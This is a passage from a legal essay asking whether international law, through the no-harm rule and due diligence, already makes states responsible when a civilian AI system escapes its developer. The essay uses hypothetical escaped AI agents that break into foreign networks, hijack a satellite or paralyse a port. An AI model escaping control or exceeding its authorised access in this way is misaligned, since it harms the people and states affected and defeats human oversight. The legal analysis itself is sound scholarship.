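The claim that loss of control fits no existing category is easiest to test against the special treaties. Each treaty has a trigger, a fact that must exist before its duties apply. In the table, the AI system is an ordinary commercial product that has escaped from its developer in peacetime.

| Treaty or body of law | Trigger | Does the escape meet it? |
|---|---|---|
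| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germs or toxins of a type or quantity that has no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment to deliver them | No. Software is neither a germ nor a toxin. |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Toxic chemicals for purposes that the treaty does not permit, or devices to release them | No, unless the system leads somebody to make such a chemical. |
| Law of armed conflict | Armed force between states, or prolonged fighting that involves an organised armed group | No. It would apply if armed forces used the system in a war. |
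| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border | Only if the system causes such an accident. |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | A civil nuclear power plant on land | No. A data centre is not a nuclear plant, even if one powers it. |
| Space Liability Convention (1972) | Damage that a space object causes | Only if the system makes a satellite or rocket do the damage. |

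The treaties on biological and chemical weapons cover even germs and chemicals that nobody had discovered when governments signed, because the test is what a substance is for, not whether it appears on a list. The drafters thus prepared for new biology and chemistry, but not for dangers outside those fields, such as losing control of AI.

Sayapin considers the biological treaty a poor fit for private laboratories and start-ups because governments designed it to stop deliberate misuse by states. This is slightly too strong, since Article IV requires each member to prevent anyone in its territory from producing biological weapons. The better objection is that the treaty covers weapons, not accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had already broken the treaty by making anthrax as a weapon. If the same spores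 had escaped from a legitimate vaccine factory, the deaths would not have breached the treaty. A company that loses control of a commercial AI model is in the same position as the vaccine factory.

**Armed conflict.** An escaped agent could do as much damage as an air raid without starting a war in the legal sense, because it is neither a state nor an organised group with commanders and members. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons in peacetime, but a coding assistant isn't a weapon, and the United States never joined the protocol. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* explains that an expert group in Geneva is considering how international law applies to autonomous weapon systems. Even a strong treaty from that group would not cover civilian systems.

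**Nuclear accidents.** The notification convention is the closest of these treaties to what a government would want after an AI escape. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced it only two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires the host state to notify countries that may be affected "forthwith". It covers both private and state operators, and it applies as soon as a dangerous release across a border is possible.

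But the convention's duty to warn applies only to accidents involving radioactive material. Neighbouring countries would be entitled to a warning if an escaped agent disabled a reactor's cooling system, but not if it disabled every hospital in those countries.

An AI version would need a different trigger, and choosing one is not simple. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* compares other fields' rules for escalating incidents and warns that some common designs would miss AI incidents. Its proposed framework would also raise an alert for a near miss that exposed a weakness relevant to other developers or countries. An agent that left its test environment without doing any damage would qualify. Such a case may be the most useful warning anyone gets, but a rule that required serious harm would exclude it.

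The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to license nuclear power plants and keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. On the coverage view, states have similar duties for AI, but these must be inferred from the ILC's articles on prevention, whereas the Convention states the nuclear duties explicitly.

Soviet operators lost control of Cosmos 954, a satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, and in January 1978 it fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. The Space Liability Convention makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground, even without proof of carelessness. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the two governments settled for 3 million in 1981.

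The Space Liability Convention is the closest international law comes to making a state pay simply for losing control of a machine. It covers only space objects, so the result for AI could be odd. Suppose an agent built in California escaped, took over an Indian satellite that India had launched, and crashed it into an Australian town. India would owe Australia compensation under the convention, while the United States would owe nothing under it, even though the agent had escaped there.

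The cybercrime treaties don't cover loss of control either. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention requires its members to punish people who break into computers, but only when they do it intentionally. An engineer whose AI agent breaks into a hospital's network against instructions did not intend the break-in. The convention can still help police in different countries preserve and share evidence.

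### How much is missing?

The survey supports only the conclusion that no special regime applies merely because people have lost control of a civilian AI system. Supporters of the gap view draw three different conclusions about the law as a whole, some with better evidence than others.

The boldest version of this argument is that no rule applies. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Many lawyers take this to mean that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. On that reading, if no rule applied to loss of control, a government could let a developer run any experiment without supervision and would have broken no international law if the system escaped control. Sayapin makes a weaker claim, that responsibility still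 exists in legal doctrine but the control that used to justify it is disappearing.

The view that rules apply but are too vague is easier to defend. Sayapin cites the law on cyber operations, where governments widely accept that sovereignty and similar principles apply but disagree about what they require. France considers it a breach of sovereignty to penetrate its computer systems without permission, while Britain denies that sovereignty creates a separate rule of this kind. They disagree even though both are experienced military powers with excellent lawyers and have had years to consider the question. International law would give even less guidance to a regulator who wanted to know how securely a developer must contain an AI agent.

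Other supporters of the gap view accept that rules may exist but see no institution able to act on them. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that the problem of governing AI is "fundamentally institutional" because no single state or group of companies can close the gap. Llerena (2024) likewise proposes a global regime for high-risk AI, aimed at safety and accountability, with components drawn from comparable international systems. An essay in Just Security that defends existing law concedes that that law's enforcement mechanisms are "notoriously scarce".

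The NotPetya malware illustrates this scarcity. It first struck Ukraine in 2017, then spread by itself through networks around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. Several governments publicly blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, but no government took it to an international court. This was an easier case than a state's carelessness over a private company's AI would be, because the victims had identified a state that they believed had acted deliberately.

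The UN Security Council has the legal power to do more. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and it could impose similar duties for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*. But the United States and China, which host the leading developers, can each veto any order imposing such duties. Agreement may still be possible. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes the major powers as starting to agree on the most catastrophic risks while disagreeing on nearly everything else in technology.

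National courts are not an obvious substitute. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in Hawaii because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the US government's part in the project was too small to trigger the environmental statute they relied on. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, uses this dispute to study how the law might handle risks of extinction, whether or not the danger was real. A court in this position may have to rely on the same small group of experts whose work it is supposed to check, and may have no credible estimate of the probability of disaster.

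Both problems would arise in a case about a frontier AI model. Arvidsson would avoid them by having a court or agency examine whether the risk assessment is reliable, without deciding who is right about the science. It would ask who carried out the assessment, what interest they had in the result, and whether they relied on flawed or incomplete information. A judge who could not follow a machine learning paper could still notice that only employees waiting to release a model had tested it.

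### A missing category is not a missing rule

Defenders of the coverage view can accept everything in the table. They reply that general international law does not classify dangers by technology, so a rule may apply to AI even though AI has no category of its own.

*Corfu Channel* is a good precedent for this reply. When the British ships hit mines in 1946, a special treaty on naval mines already existed, the Eighth Hague Convention of 1907, but it applied only in wartime, and Britain and Albania were at peace. A survey like the one above would have found a gap between the treaties. The ICJ still held that Albania had a duty to warn the ships, based on "general and well-recognized principles", including considerations of humanity that it thought even more exacting in peace than in war. *Trail Smelter* also supports the reply, since the tribunal held Canada responsible even though there was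 no general treaty on sulphur dioxide.

This answers the argument that no rule can apply because no treaty mentions AI. The gap view remains plausible, though, because the rules of general law still apply only under certain conditions, even if those conditions don't concern technology. Many of its prohibitions apply only when a state acts. The Partnership on AI explains in an essay for Just Security, for example, that states may not use AI agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or interfere coercively in its affairs. But nobody is using an agent that has escaped. Without those prohibitions, little general law applies to an escaped civilian system except the host state's duty of care. Human rights law helps where lives are at risk, but for a paralysed port or a wrecked banking system, the coverage view depends heavily on the no-harm rule and the Corfu Channel principle.

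Sayapin argues that international law is aimed at the wrong object, but would still rely on the same duty of due diligence and strengthen it. Under what Sayapin calls "organised vigilance", states would have a continuous duty to look for risks and reduce them throughout a technology's development. Risk assessments would be compulsory before high-impact AI systems go into use, and states would need permanent institutions capable of doing this work.

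The coverage view claims that the law already requires much of this. Sayapin treats present-day due diligence as a duty to avoid clearly attributable harm once it becomes visible, but that description is too narrow for environmental law at least, where *Pulp Mills* and the ILC's articles already call for assessment in advance. If a stronger duty of care would deal with the risk, as Sayapin concedes, the actor-based structure of international law cannot be the fundamental obstacle, because due diligence works by making an actor, the state, responsible for watching over a system.

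The concession has limits, however. Sayapin also wants states to share information and oversee dangerous technologies jointly as a primary obligation, and thinks that some technologies need "collective constraint independent of unilateral consent". The existing duty does not go that far, since the ILC's articles give the countries at risk no veto. If a government sincerely assessed an AI project, consulted everyone and then took a risk that the rest of the world considered reckless, other states could only argue afterwards that it had not been careful enough. Due diligence gives them no right to stop the project, however strictly courts interpret it, because it leaves the decision with the host state. States would have to agree on new rules to control the most dangerous systems jointly.

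## Whether states accept the duty outside environmental law

The modern rulings that explain the no-harm rule in detail, *Pulp Mills* and the 2025 climate opinion, both concern the environment. If the rule applies only to environmental harm, most of the duties that a host state would have under the coverage view apply only where an AI system causes pollution.

Governments have published little about how the rule applies to AI, but they have argued for more than a decade about whether it applies to cyberspace. That debate is the closest available comparison, because an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers causes damage through the same networks as a hacker.

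### The limit to physical consequences

The ILC's 2001 articles cover only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude economic policy. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates may put people in a neighbouring country out of work, but the articles don't require it to consult that country first.

The limit is stricter than it looks, because the Commission's commentary requires the activity itself to have a physical quality and the harm to result from that quality. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons to start a war.

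A fire at a data centre that sent toxic smoke across a border would clearly meet this test. But if an AI agent escaped from the data centre and opened the gates of a foreign dam, people might drown. That harm would be physical, but it would result from the agent's instructions, not from the machines' heat or electricity. If instructions counted as physical because they travel through cables as signals, so would a central bank's announcement, and the limit would exclude almost nothing. If the agent only wiped a port's booking records, there might be no physical damage.

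Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *Cyber Due Diligence*, argue that the no-harm rule covers both physical and non-physical harm done through computers. They rely on the rule's origins outside environmental law. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal described a duty to protect other states against "injurious acts", and the precedents it consulted concerned weapons and the treatment of foreigners as well as pollution. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ connected prevention with the Corfu Channel principle. Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the ILC's early work on the subject, wrote in 1983 that there was "never an intention" to restrict it to ecological questions. Coco and de Souza Dias conclude that significant harm can include large financial losses, corrupted data and networks that stop working.

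This history is good evidence against the claim that the rule was only ever about the environment. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the harm must be physical, because the ILC adopted that limit 18 years after Quentin-Baxter's remark. A better reply to the second claim is that the limit applies to the articles and not necessarily to customary law. The articles expressly leave states' other customary duties intact, and the reason for the limit, which concerned economic policies, doesn't apply to an escaped AI agent. But supporters of the coverage view would then be taking the detailed steps, such as risk assessment and notification, from articles that may exclude software, and would need separate authority for applying them to software.

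### What the UN expert groups agreed

In 2015, one of several UN groups of government experts on how states should behave in cyberspace agreed that a state "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information and communications technologies. This is close to the Corfu Channel principle, which the ICJ had called an "obligation", but the experts wrote "should" and listed their version among "voluntary, non-binding" norms. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus.

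The 2021 group included experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. It still called the norm voluntary but explained it in more detail. Under the norm, a state should take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the problem if it knows that such an act is coming from its territory, or if another state notifies it in good faith. The norm doesn't require a state to monitor everything that happens on its networks, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

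In 2021, a parallel working group open to every UN member could not agree on even non-binding language about due diligence (Kenny 2023, *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*). The chair moved the subject to a separate summary of issues too controversial for the group's report. The successor group, the UN OEWG, again reaffirmed 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms" in its final report, completed in 2025.

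On the gap view, these reports show that governments do not consider themselves legally bound. Supporters of the coverage view can point out that the 2021 experts described norms and existing law as sitting "alongside each other". Adopting a voluntary norm does not imply that the law doesn't already require the same conduct. Still, governments that believed they had a legal duty would have had an obvious reason to say so, and for ten years they could not agree to say it.

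The norm's wording also fits loss of control badly. An internationally wrongful act is normally a breach of international law by a state, and an AI agent that escapes from a private company is not acting for any state. Coco and de Souza Dias prefer the ICJ's broader phrase, "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert guide to cyber law, also covers private conduct that would have been unlawful if the host state had done it. That could include an escaped agent's attack on a foreign port, but no government had such a case in mind when the experts wrote the manual.

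### What individual governments have said

Coco and de Souza Dias and Kenny quote many of the national statements on whether states have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. These six show the range:

| State | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | July 2019 | Due diligence is "an obligation in its own right". |
| Finland | February 2020 | States must not knowingly allow "activities that cause serious harm to other States, whether using ICTs or otherwise". |
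| France | 2020 | States "have the obligation to not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for cyber acts that international law prohibits. |
| Israel | December 2020 | The UN norm "does not, at this point in time, translate into a binding rule" in cyberspace. |
| United Kingdom | June 2021 | State practice is not yet "sufficient to establish a specific customary international law rule". |
| United States | 2021 | It "has not identified the State practice and opinio juris" to support a general obligation. (*Opinio juris* is the belief that the law requires the practice.) |

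Finland's statement best supports the view that general international law already covers this risk, because the words "or otherwise" imply that the duty doesn't depend on the technology. The Dutch statement, reproduced on the UN's Cyber Policy Portal, limits the duty to cases with serious consequences, which need not include physical damage. The French government applies the duty to private actors in its territory as well as public ones.

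Ireland also treats the duty as law. In its 2023 position paper, it accepted that the duty can require a state to prevent harmful cyber activities, not just stop them. But its example, in the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, is a state that knows of an identifiable risk that people in its jurisdiction "intend" to conduct such activities. A developer that loses control of a model doesn't intend to conduct them, so even a government with this relatively broad view would have to extend it to cover loss of control.

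None of the three doubters (the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand) denies that states ever have a duty to prevent harm abroad. The British statement concerns a specific rule for cyberspace, and the Israeli one leaves room for a rule to develop. Israel's reason is directly relevant to AI, however. In its text on the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel warns against applying rules from a different context to the cyber domain, and gives environmental law as an example. New Zealand, which was "not yet convinced" in December 2020, added that any duty should apply only when a state actually knows of the activity, not when it should have known. Argentina has denied that there is any such duty in cybersecurity.

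The states on each side are hard to count. Kenny's 2023 article names 14 states whose statements may support a binding duty, most of them European, though Japan's position is ambiguous. It names five that doubt or reject the duty. But Coco and de Souza Dias count Australia as a supporter, because its government wrote that sovereignty brings "corresponding responsibilities", while Kenny places it among states that use non-mandatory language. Kenny puts China in the same group, although China declared in 2021 that no state "shall knowingly allow" its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. "Shall" normally indicates a duty. China's position matters more than most because the country hosts many of the leading AI developers outside the United States.

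The largest addition since 2023 is the African Union's 2024 common position, which also treats due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. Kurosaki (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that the union's 55 members have overwhelmingly been targets of cyber operations. With them included, the states on record for a binding duty far outnumber those against it. But in June 2026 UNIDIR found that governments still interpreted the duty differently and had not settled its legal status, how much a state must know or how serious the harm must be.

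### The objection to a general duty

Kenny makes the most detailed case against the idea that states already have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Kenny argues that due diligence is only a measure of how well a state has performed some other duty, so a court must first find a "primary rule", one that requires states to do something in a particular area, before asking whether a state was diligent. McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, had also concluded that international law has no general principle of due diligence.

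Kenny then argues that the usual precedents are too narrow to supply a primary rule for cyberspace. Albania's duty in *Corfu Channel* came from the right of foreign ships to pass through its waters, and the no-harm rule developed in environmental law. In a 2007 case about the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, but cautioned that it was not setting out general law for all duties of prevention.

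Kenny also knows of no state that has acted against harmful cyber operations on its territory because it believed the law required it to. Several states, including the United States and Britain, openly carry out cyber operations against systems abroad and consider them lawful. If a general duty existed, it would apply far beyond computers. For example, a government that let its banks collapse and started a global financial crisis might have broken international law, although states have agreed only on non-binding standards in that area.

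The banking example is the best of these points. Without some limit, a general no-harm rule would cover much of ordinary economic policy, which the ILC wanted to avoid. The example is also a reason not to apply the rule to passive loss of control, which looks more like an economic trend than a hazardous activity.

The argument from offensive operations is less convincing, because a government can spy on foreign networks and still accept a duty to stop private companies from wrecking them. Kenny's reading of *Corfu Channel* is also too narrow. The ICJ's list of principles includes both the freedom of maritime communication and "every State's obligation" not to let others misuse its territory. The judges would have had no need to list the obligation separately if it were only a consequence of that freedom.

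Both sides agree that due diligence is a standard and not a rule, but they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Coco and de Souza Dias presume that general rules apply to every activity unless states have made an exception, so a government that denied a duty over AI would have to show that states had excluded AI. Kenny thinks a duty covers a new area only if states have accepted it there through their practice, and there is hardly any such practice on loss of control.

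The default position is easier to defend for a rule that was general from the start, as the ICJ's opinion on nuclear weapons shows. There is a good case that the Corfu Channel principle is such a rule. The case is weaker for the no-harm rule, because the ICJ has applied it only to the environment, although the *Trail Smelter* tribunal used broader language. A host state's duty to stop an AI agent that it knows is attacking foreign computers therefore has firmer support than a duty to license and test the model beforehand.

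### If the main host state denies the duty

The United States hosts OpenAI and Anthropic, so its doubts matter more than most countries' doubts. A customary rule can form without every state's agreement, but it needs more than a majority. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the ICJ required state practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform" and to include states "whose interests are specially affected".

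The United States would be specially affected by a duty to supervise AI developers, because it would have more of them to supervise than almost any other state. But so would countries whose hospitals and ports an escaped system could shut down. If only states that host developers counted, the states that would owe the duty could prevent it from forming. American opposition is therefore a serious obstacle, but it should not be enough on its own to block the duty.

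Even if the rule exists, the United States might claim to be a *persistent objector*, a state that is not bound by a customary rule because it opposed the rule while it was forming and has opposed it ever since. The classic example is a 1951 case between Britain and Norway about fishing waters. Britain argued that a state could not claim a bay more than ten miles wide as its own waters. The ICJ found no such general rule, and added that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it on its coast. In 2018 the ILC concluded that a state must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently.

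Whether the United States could meet these conditions depends on when the rule formed. If the Corfu Channel principle was already general law in 1949, an American objection in 2021 came 72 years too late. The United States would also have to explain why it relied on similar duties against Britain over the Civil War ships and against Canada in *Trail Smelter*. If states need a separate rule for AI, that rule is still forming at best, and the United States can still object.

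The 2021 statement might not be enough in either case. A government that has "not identified" the evidence for a rule has expressed doubt but has not quite refused to be bound. The statement also concerned cyber activities, not the supervision of companies that build AI.

If the American objection succeeded and an agent escaped from a developer in California and paralysed the port of Rotterdam, the Dutch government could not use the duty to complain that the United States had failed to supervise the developer. But if copies of the agent were running on servers in Ireland or Finland, the Netherlands could ask those governments to shut them down, because both have accepted a duty not to let others misuse their territory. The objection would therefore leave a gap at the source of the escape, where prevention matters most.

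The United States has a reason to reconsider its position on the duty. Kurosaki describes a related problem with sovereignty in cyberspace, where American and British officials have avoided firm rules partly to stay free to enter foreign networks. This leaves them without a clear legal basis for complaint when somebody steals or corrupts their AI models. Similarly, a government that denied any duty to prevent AI escapes would be in a poor position to complain if an escaped agent from a Chinese laboratory disabled its hospitals. American lawyers may find the duty more attractive as foreign developers catch up.

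### What would settle the question

No state seems to have made a legal claim against another over the 2026 incidents, although van Benthem notes on EJIL: Talk! that one of them involved an Australian government website. A formal protest accusing the host state of failing in its duty of care would be the first real evidence of how governments apply that duty to AI, and the host's reply would be at least as important.

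The ILC may clarify the law first. In 2025 it took up due diligence in international law as a topic and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work. In *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings (2024) had traced the concept to 19th-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners, which supports the claim that it did not begin in environmental law. Her first report, of March 2026, covers cyberspace but leaves the legal character of due diligence open. The Commission has asked governments for examples of their practice, so a state that wanted the duty to cover AI could say so in its reply.

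The Commission's members are wary of generalising from environmental law. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, warned in July that some environmental rules might fit general international law "only through distortion". He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the requirements for environmental impact assessments as details specific to environmental law. Under this compromise, states would have a general duty not to allow harmful activities, which could cover loss of control of AI, but they might not have a duty to assess risks in advance.

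An ICJ ruling would carry more weight. In a lecture, Ridings asked whether the climate opinion had allowed for a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or had kept due diligence tied to particular rules. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court directly whether the duty to prevent harm covers damage through computer networks, including damage by AI systems that nobody controls. The request would need a majority vote but not American consent. The opinion would not be binding, but if the Court answered yes, the United States would have to argue that it was an exception to the rule and could no longer just say that it had not found evidence for the rule.

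The clearest evidence of acceptance would be an American statement that international law requires the United States to take reasonable care over the AI systems its companies build. A payment to victims would be weaker evidence. In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test in the Pacific injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States later paid Japan $2 million, but expressly "without reference to the question of legal liability", so the payment did little to show what the law required.

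## Whether the duty binds before harm occurs and when the harm was not foreseen

A government that accepted a duty of care over AI systems could still argue before an accident that it had breached nothing because no harm had occurred, and after an accident that nobody had foreseen that a system would fail in that way. If both defences worked, the duty would offer little protection against loss of control. It would offer none against the strict kind, which is permanent and affects everyone, because the breach would occur at about the time when nobody was left to bring a claim.

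### The rule that a breach waits for the event

The first defence has good authority behind it. In 2001, the ILC completed both its articles on preventing transboundary harm and a more influential set, the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which covers when a state has broken international law and what follows. Under Article 14(3) of the second set, if a state has an obligation to prevent a given event, the breach "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event does.

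Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who led this work in the 1970s, had proposed a blunter version. His 1978 draft, in the records of the International Law Commission, provided that there was "no breach" of an obligation to prevent an event unless the event followed the state's failure to prevent it. The Commission later deleted his article and kept only a paragraph about timing, under which the breach occurs when the event does. The deletion may not have changed the rule, since that paragraph already implies that there is no breach without the event. But the paragraph covers only obligations to prevent "a given event", so a lawyer can still argue that a particular duty is not of that kind.

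Suppose a state has to protect foreign embassies, and its guards sleep through a night when no attack occurs. Under Ago's approach, the foreign states have no legal claim, because nobody attacked their embassies. Without some rule like this, governments could constantly accuse each other of taking too few precautions against things that never happened.

The main judicial authority is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called the *Bosnian Genocide* case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosniak men and boys. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia, which had armed and financed those forces. The Court found that Serbia had not itself committed genocide but had violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it.

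The judges described the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct, which required Serbia to take the measures within its power that might have helped prevent it. Yet in paragraph 431 they held that a state can be responsible for breaching the duty "only if genocide was actually committed", and cited Article 14(3) as the general rule.

Under the same paragraph, the duty to act starts earlier, as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The judges thought it would be absurd if a duty to prevent genocide began only after the killing had started. A state can therefore be under this duty for years without breaching it, however little it does. If the same rule applied to AI, a host state would have to supervise a dangerous project from the start, but no other government could accuse it of breaking the law until a system had done damage.

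Coco and Dias, who otherwise take the coverage view, accept this for both the Corfu Channel principle and the no-harm rule. They add that a breach of the no-harm rule arises only when harm has occurred and the host state has then failed to compensate the victim. On that reading, a state could take no precautions and still comply with the rule, provided that it compensated the victim afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with the ILC's general commentary in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, which places prevention in the phase before harm occurs and describes it as preferable because compensation often cannot restore what people have lost.

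### Careless but lucky

*L'obbligo di prevenzione del genocidio e la distinzione fra obblighi di condotta*, an Italian article on the duty to prevent genocide, identifies a problem with the Court's reasoning. Under an obligation of conduct, a state that makes proper efforts has complied even if the event happens, so a state that makes no effort should be in breach even if the event doesn't happen. The article considers several explanations for the ILC's opposite position. One is that the occurrence of genocide is part of the duty itself, in which case the duty is not really one of conduct. Another is that its occurrence is an extra condition for holding the state responsible.

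Many countries' traffic laws draw a similar distinction between dangerous driving and causing death by dangerous driving. Somebody who drives past a school at 100 miles an hour commits the first offence even if nobody is hurt. Article 14(3) applies to duties that resemble the second offence, but it does not establish which offence the no-harm rule resembles.

Oyarzábal offered the ILC a possible answer in July 2026. When a rule specifies what a careful state must do, doing it is the result the rule requires, so the supposed conflict between conduct and result disappears. For example, if the no-harm rule required a host state to license AI developers, the state would fail to comply by not licensing them, whether or not any AI escaped. But Oyarzábal was speaking as one member of the Commission, about due diligence in general, and did not mention Article 14(3).

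### The road beside the San Juan

A state can breach some duties connected with prevention without causing any harm. The best example comes from a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan river. In December 2010 Costa Rica began building a road about 160 kilometres long, most of it along the river. Nicaragua complained that soil from the construction was washing into the water.

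The ICJ held in 2015 that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact before it started building the road. The project carried a risk of significant harm because the road was long and close to the river, and storms or earthquakes could send earth down the slopes. Costa Rica argued that it faced an emergency because Nicaraguan troops had entered disputed land nearby. The judges rejected this argument, partly because a road that would take years to finish could not have dealt with an emergency. They also found that Costa Rica's later studies did not make up for the missing assessment.

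The Court found that Nicaragua had not proved that sediment from the road, which made up at most about 2% of the river's sediment, had caused significant harm. It still found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the risk of such harm.

The judgment also held that a state must check for a risk of significant harm before starting an activity that could affect another state's environment. If there is such a risk, the state needs to do a full assessment. Costa Rica could not show that it had done even the initial check. In a joined case about Nicaragua's dredging of the same river, the judges found no such risk, so Nicaragua had not needed a full assessment.

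If the same duty applies to AI, a host state would breach it by letting a developer give a powerful model unsupervised internet access before anyone had checked what the model might do abroad. The breach would date from that decision, even if the model caused no harm. Coco and Dias likewise class the duty to assess as requiring a specific result, unlike the general duty to make efforts.

### What the climate opinion says about breach without harm

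Brunnée (2025), in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, explains that under the 2015 judgment a state could breach the procedural part of prevention, such as the duty to assess, without causing harm, but apparently could breach the duty to prevent harm only if harm occurred. Several ICJ judges had criticised this separation. Brunnée has long argued that causing harm is not an element of the duty, and thinks that in 2025 the Court "could not have been more explicit" in agreeing.

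The United Nations text of the 2025 opinion contains four statements that support this view:

- A state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment even where "no harm has yet been caused", as long as there is a risk of it.
- Wrongful acts may include failing to regulate emissions and failing to conduct environmental impact assessments.
- Causing damage is not a requirement for responsibility "as such". A state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not".
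- The duties to stop a wrongful act and not to repeat it apply "irrespective of the existence of harm". Reparation requires damage and a causal link to the wrongful act.

Together the statements make a good case that a state can breach the duty before harm occurs, but the opinion is less explicit than Brunnée suggests. The third statement is about responsibility in general and leaves open whether breaching a particular duty, such as the duty to prevent genocide, requires harm. Brunnée makes it sound more specific by joining it to a sentence from six paragraphs earlier about failing to protect the climate.

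Another passage of the climate opinion suggests the opposite, because it describes the wrongful conduct as "actions or omissions causing significant harm to the climate system". Some participants relied on Article 14 to determine when a breach occurs, but the judges declined to decide this because it would depend on the facts of a particular case. They had already found that emissions were causing significant harm, so they did not need to settle how the duty applies to a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, which is the only situation where the answer matters for strict loss of control.

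A defender of the late-breach rule can therefore say that *Bosnian Genocide* still stands. The reply is that the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent a defined crime, which is plainly "a given event", whereas the no-harm rule responds to risk, so a state that ignores a risk has already failed to do what the rule requires. This reply is persuasive but not conclusive, because the ICJ has also described the no-harm rule as a duty to avoid activities "causing significant damage", and damage is an event.

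Even if a state can breach the duty before harm occurs, not every state without an AI licensing law would be in breach, because the duty applies only to a state with an activity under its jurisdiction or control that carries a risk of significant harm. Few states host developers whose systems might escape and disable a foreign port. For those that do, the better reading of the 2025 opinion is that breach can occur before harm, though a state could reasonably argue otherwise.

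### What a government has to know

The second defence depends on whether a state must have known of a danger (*actual* knowledge) or whether it is enough that it ought to have known (*constructive* knowledge). The Tehran hostages case of 1980 is a simple example of actual knowledge, because the US embassy appealed to the Iranian authorities for help while militants were attacking it. UNIDIR derives two conditions for responsibility from that case and *Corfu Channel*: the state knew of the harm, and it could realistically have done something about it.

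*Bosnian Genocide* shows how constructive knowledge works. The judges cleared Serbia of complicity because they did not find that its leaders had known for certain that genocide was about to happen. But they held that, for the duty to prevent, it was enough that those leaders could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy Srebrenica. Before any harm occurs, the host state of an AI company can use the judgment to argue that it has not yet committed a breach, but the judgment would make it hard to argue later that nobody had told it exactly what would happen.

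A state can't avoid responsibility by failing to look for risks, because it also has to keep up with science. Oyarzábal observes that due diligence has always required a state to be as vigilant in identifying risks as a good government would be, and that a state should know more as technology improves. He also wants the ILC to analyse the "ought to have known" standard more rigorously, which suggests that the standard is still fairly loose.

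New Zealand, for one, does not accept constructive knowledge in cyberspace. Even where constructive knowledge is enough, someone has to prove what a careful government would have discovered. *Rethinking the territorial tort exception in the age of proxy states* identifies the resulting gap, in which victims have to prove that a state knew about attacks that are hard to trace.

### A duty to monitor

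One way to close the gap is to require states to monitor. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues that a duty to monitor networks and infrastructure is the most important step in fulfilling the obligation to prevent cross-border cyber harm. A state under this duty could not easily plead ignorance, because its ignorance would be evidence that it had failed to monitor.

The proposal goes further than the UN experts did in 2021. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, says that due diligence in cyberspace does not entail any duty of prevention. ORF's *The responsibility to inspect*, from an Indian think tank, points out that the more a state monitors, the more likely it is to be liable for harmful activity it fails to stop. A government might therefore reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look.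 Constructive knowledge reduces the incentive not to look, because it lets a court treat a state that refused to look as if it had looked.

Okwori acknowledges that monitoring raises problems of privacy and state capacity, but leaves them for others to resolve. These problems are serious if monitoring means inspecting everybody's internet traffic, but supervising AI developers is a much narrower task. A host state would have to monitor a small number of easily identified companies, and could do so by requiring test results and incident reports, without inspecting private communications. The climate opinion gives some support for this kind of monitoring, since it requires states to back their rules for public and private operators with "effective enforcement and monitoring mechanisms".

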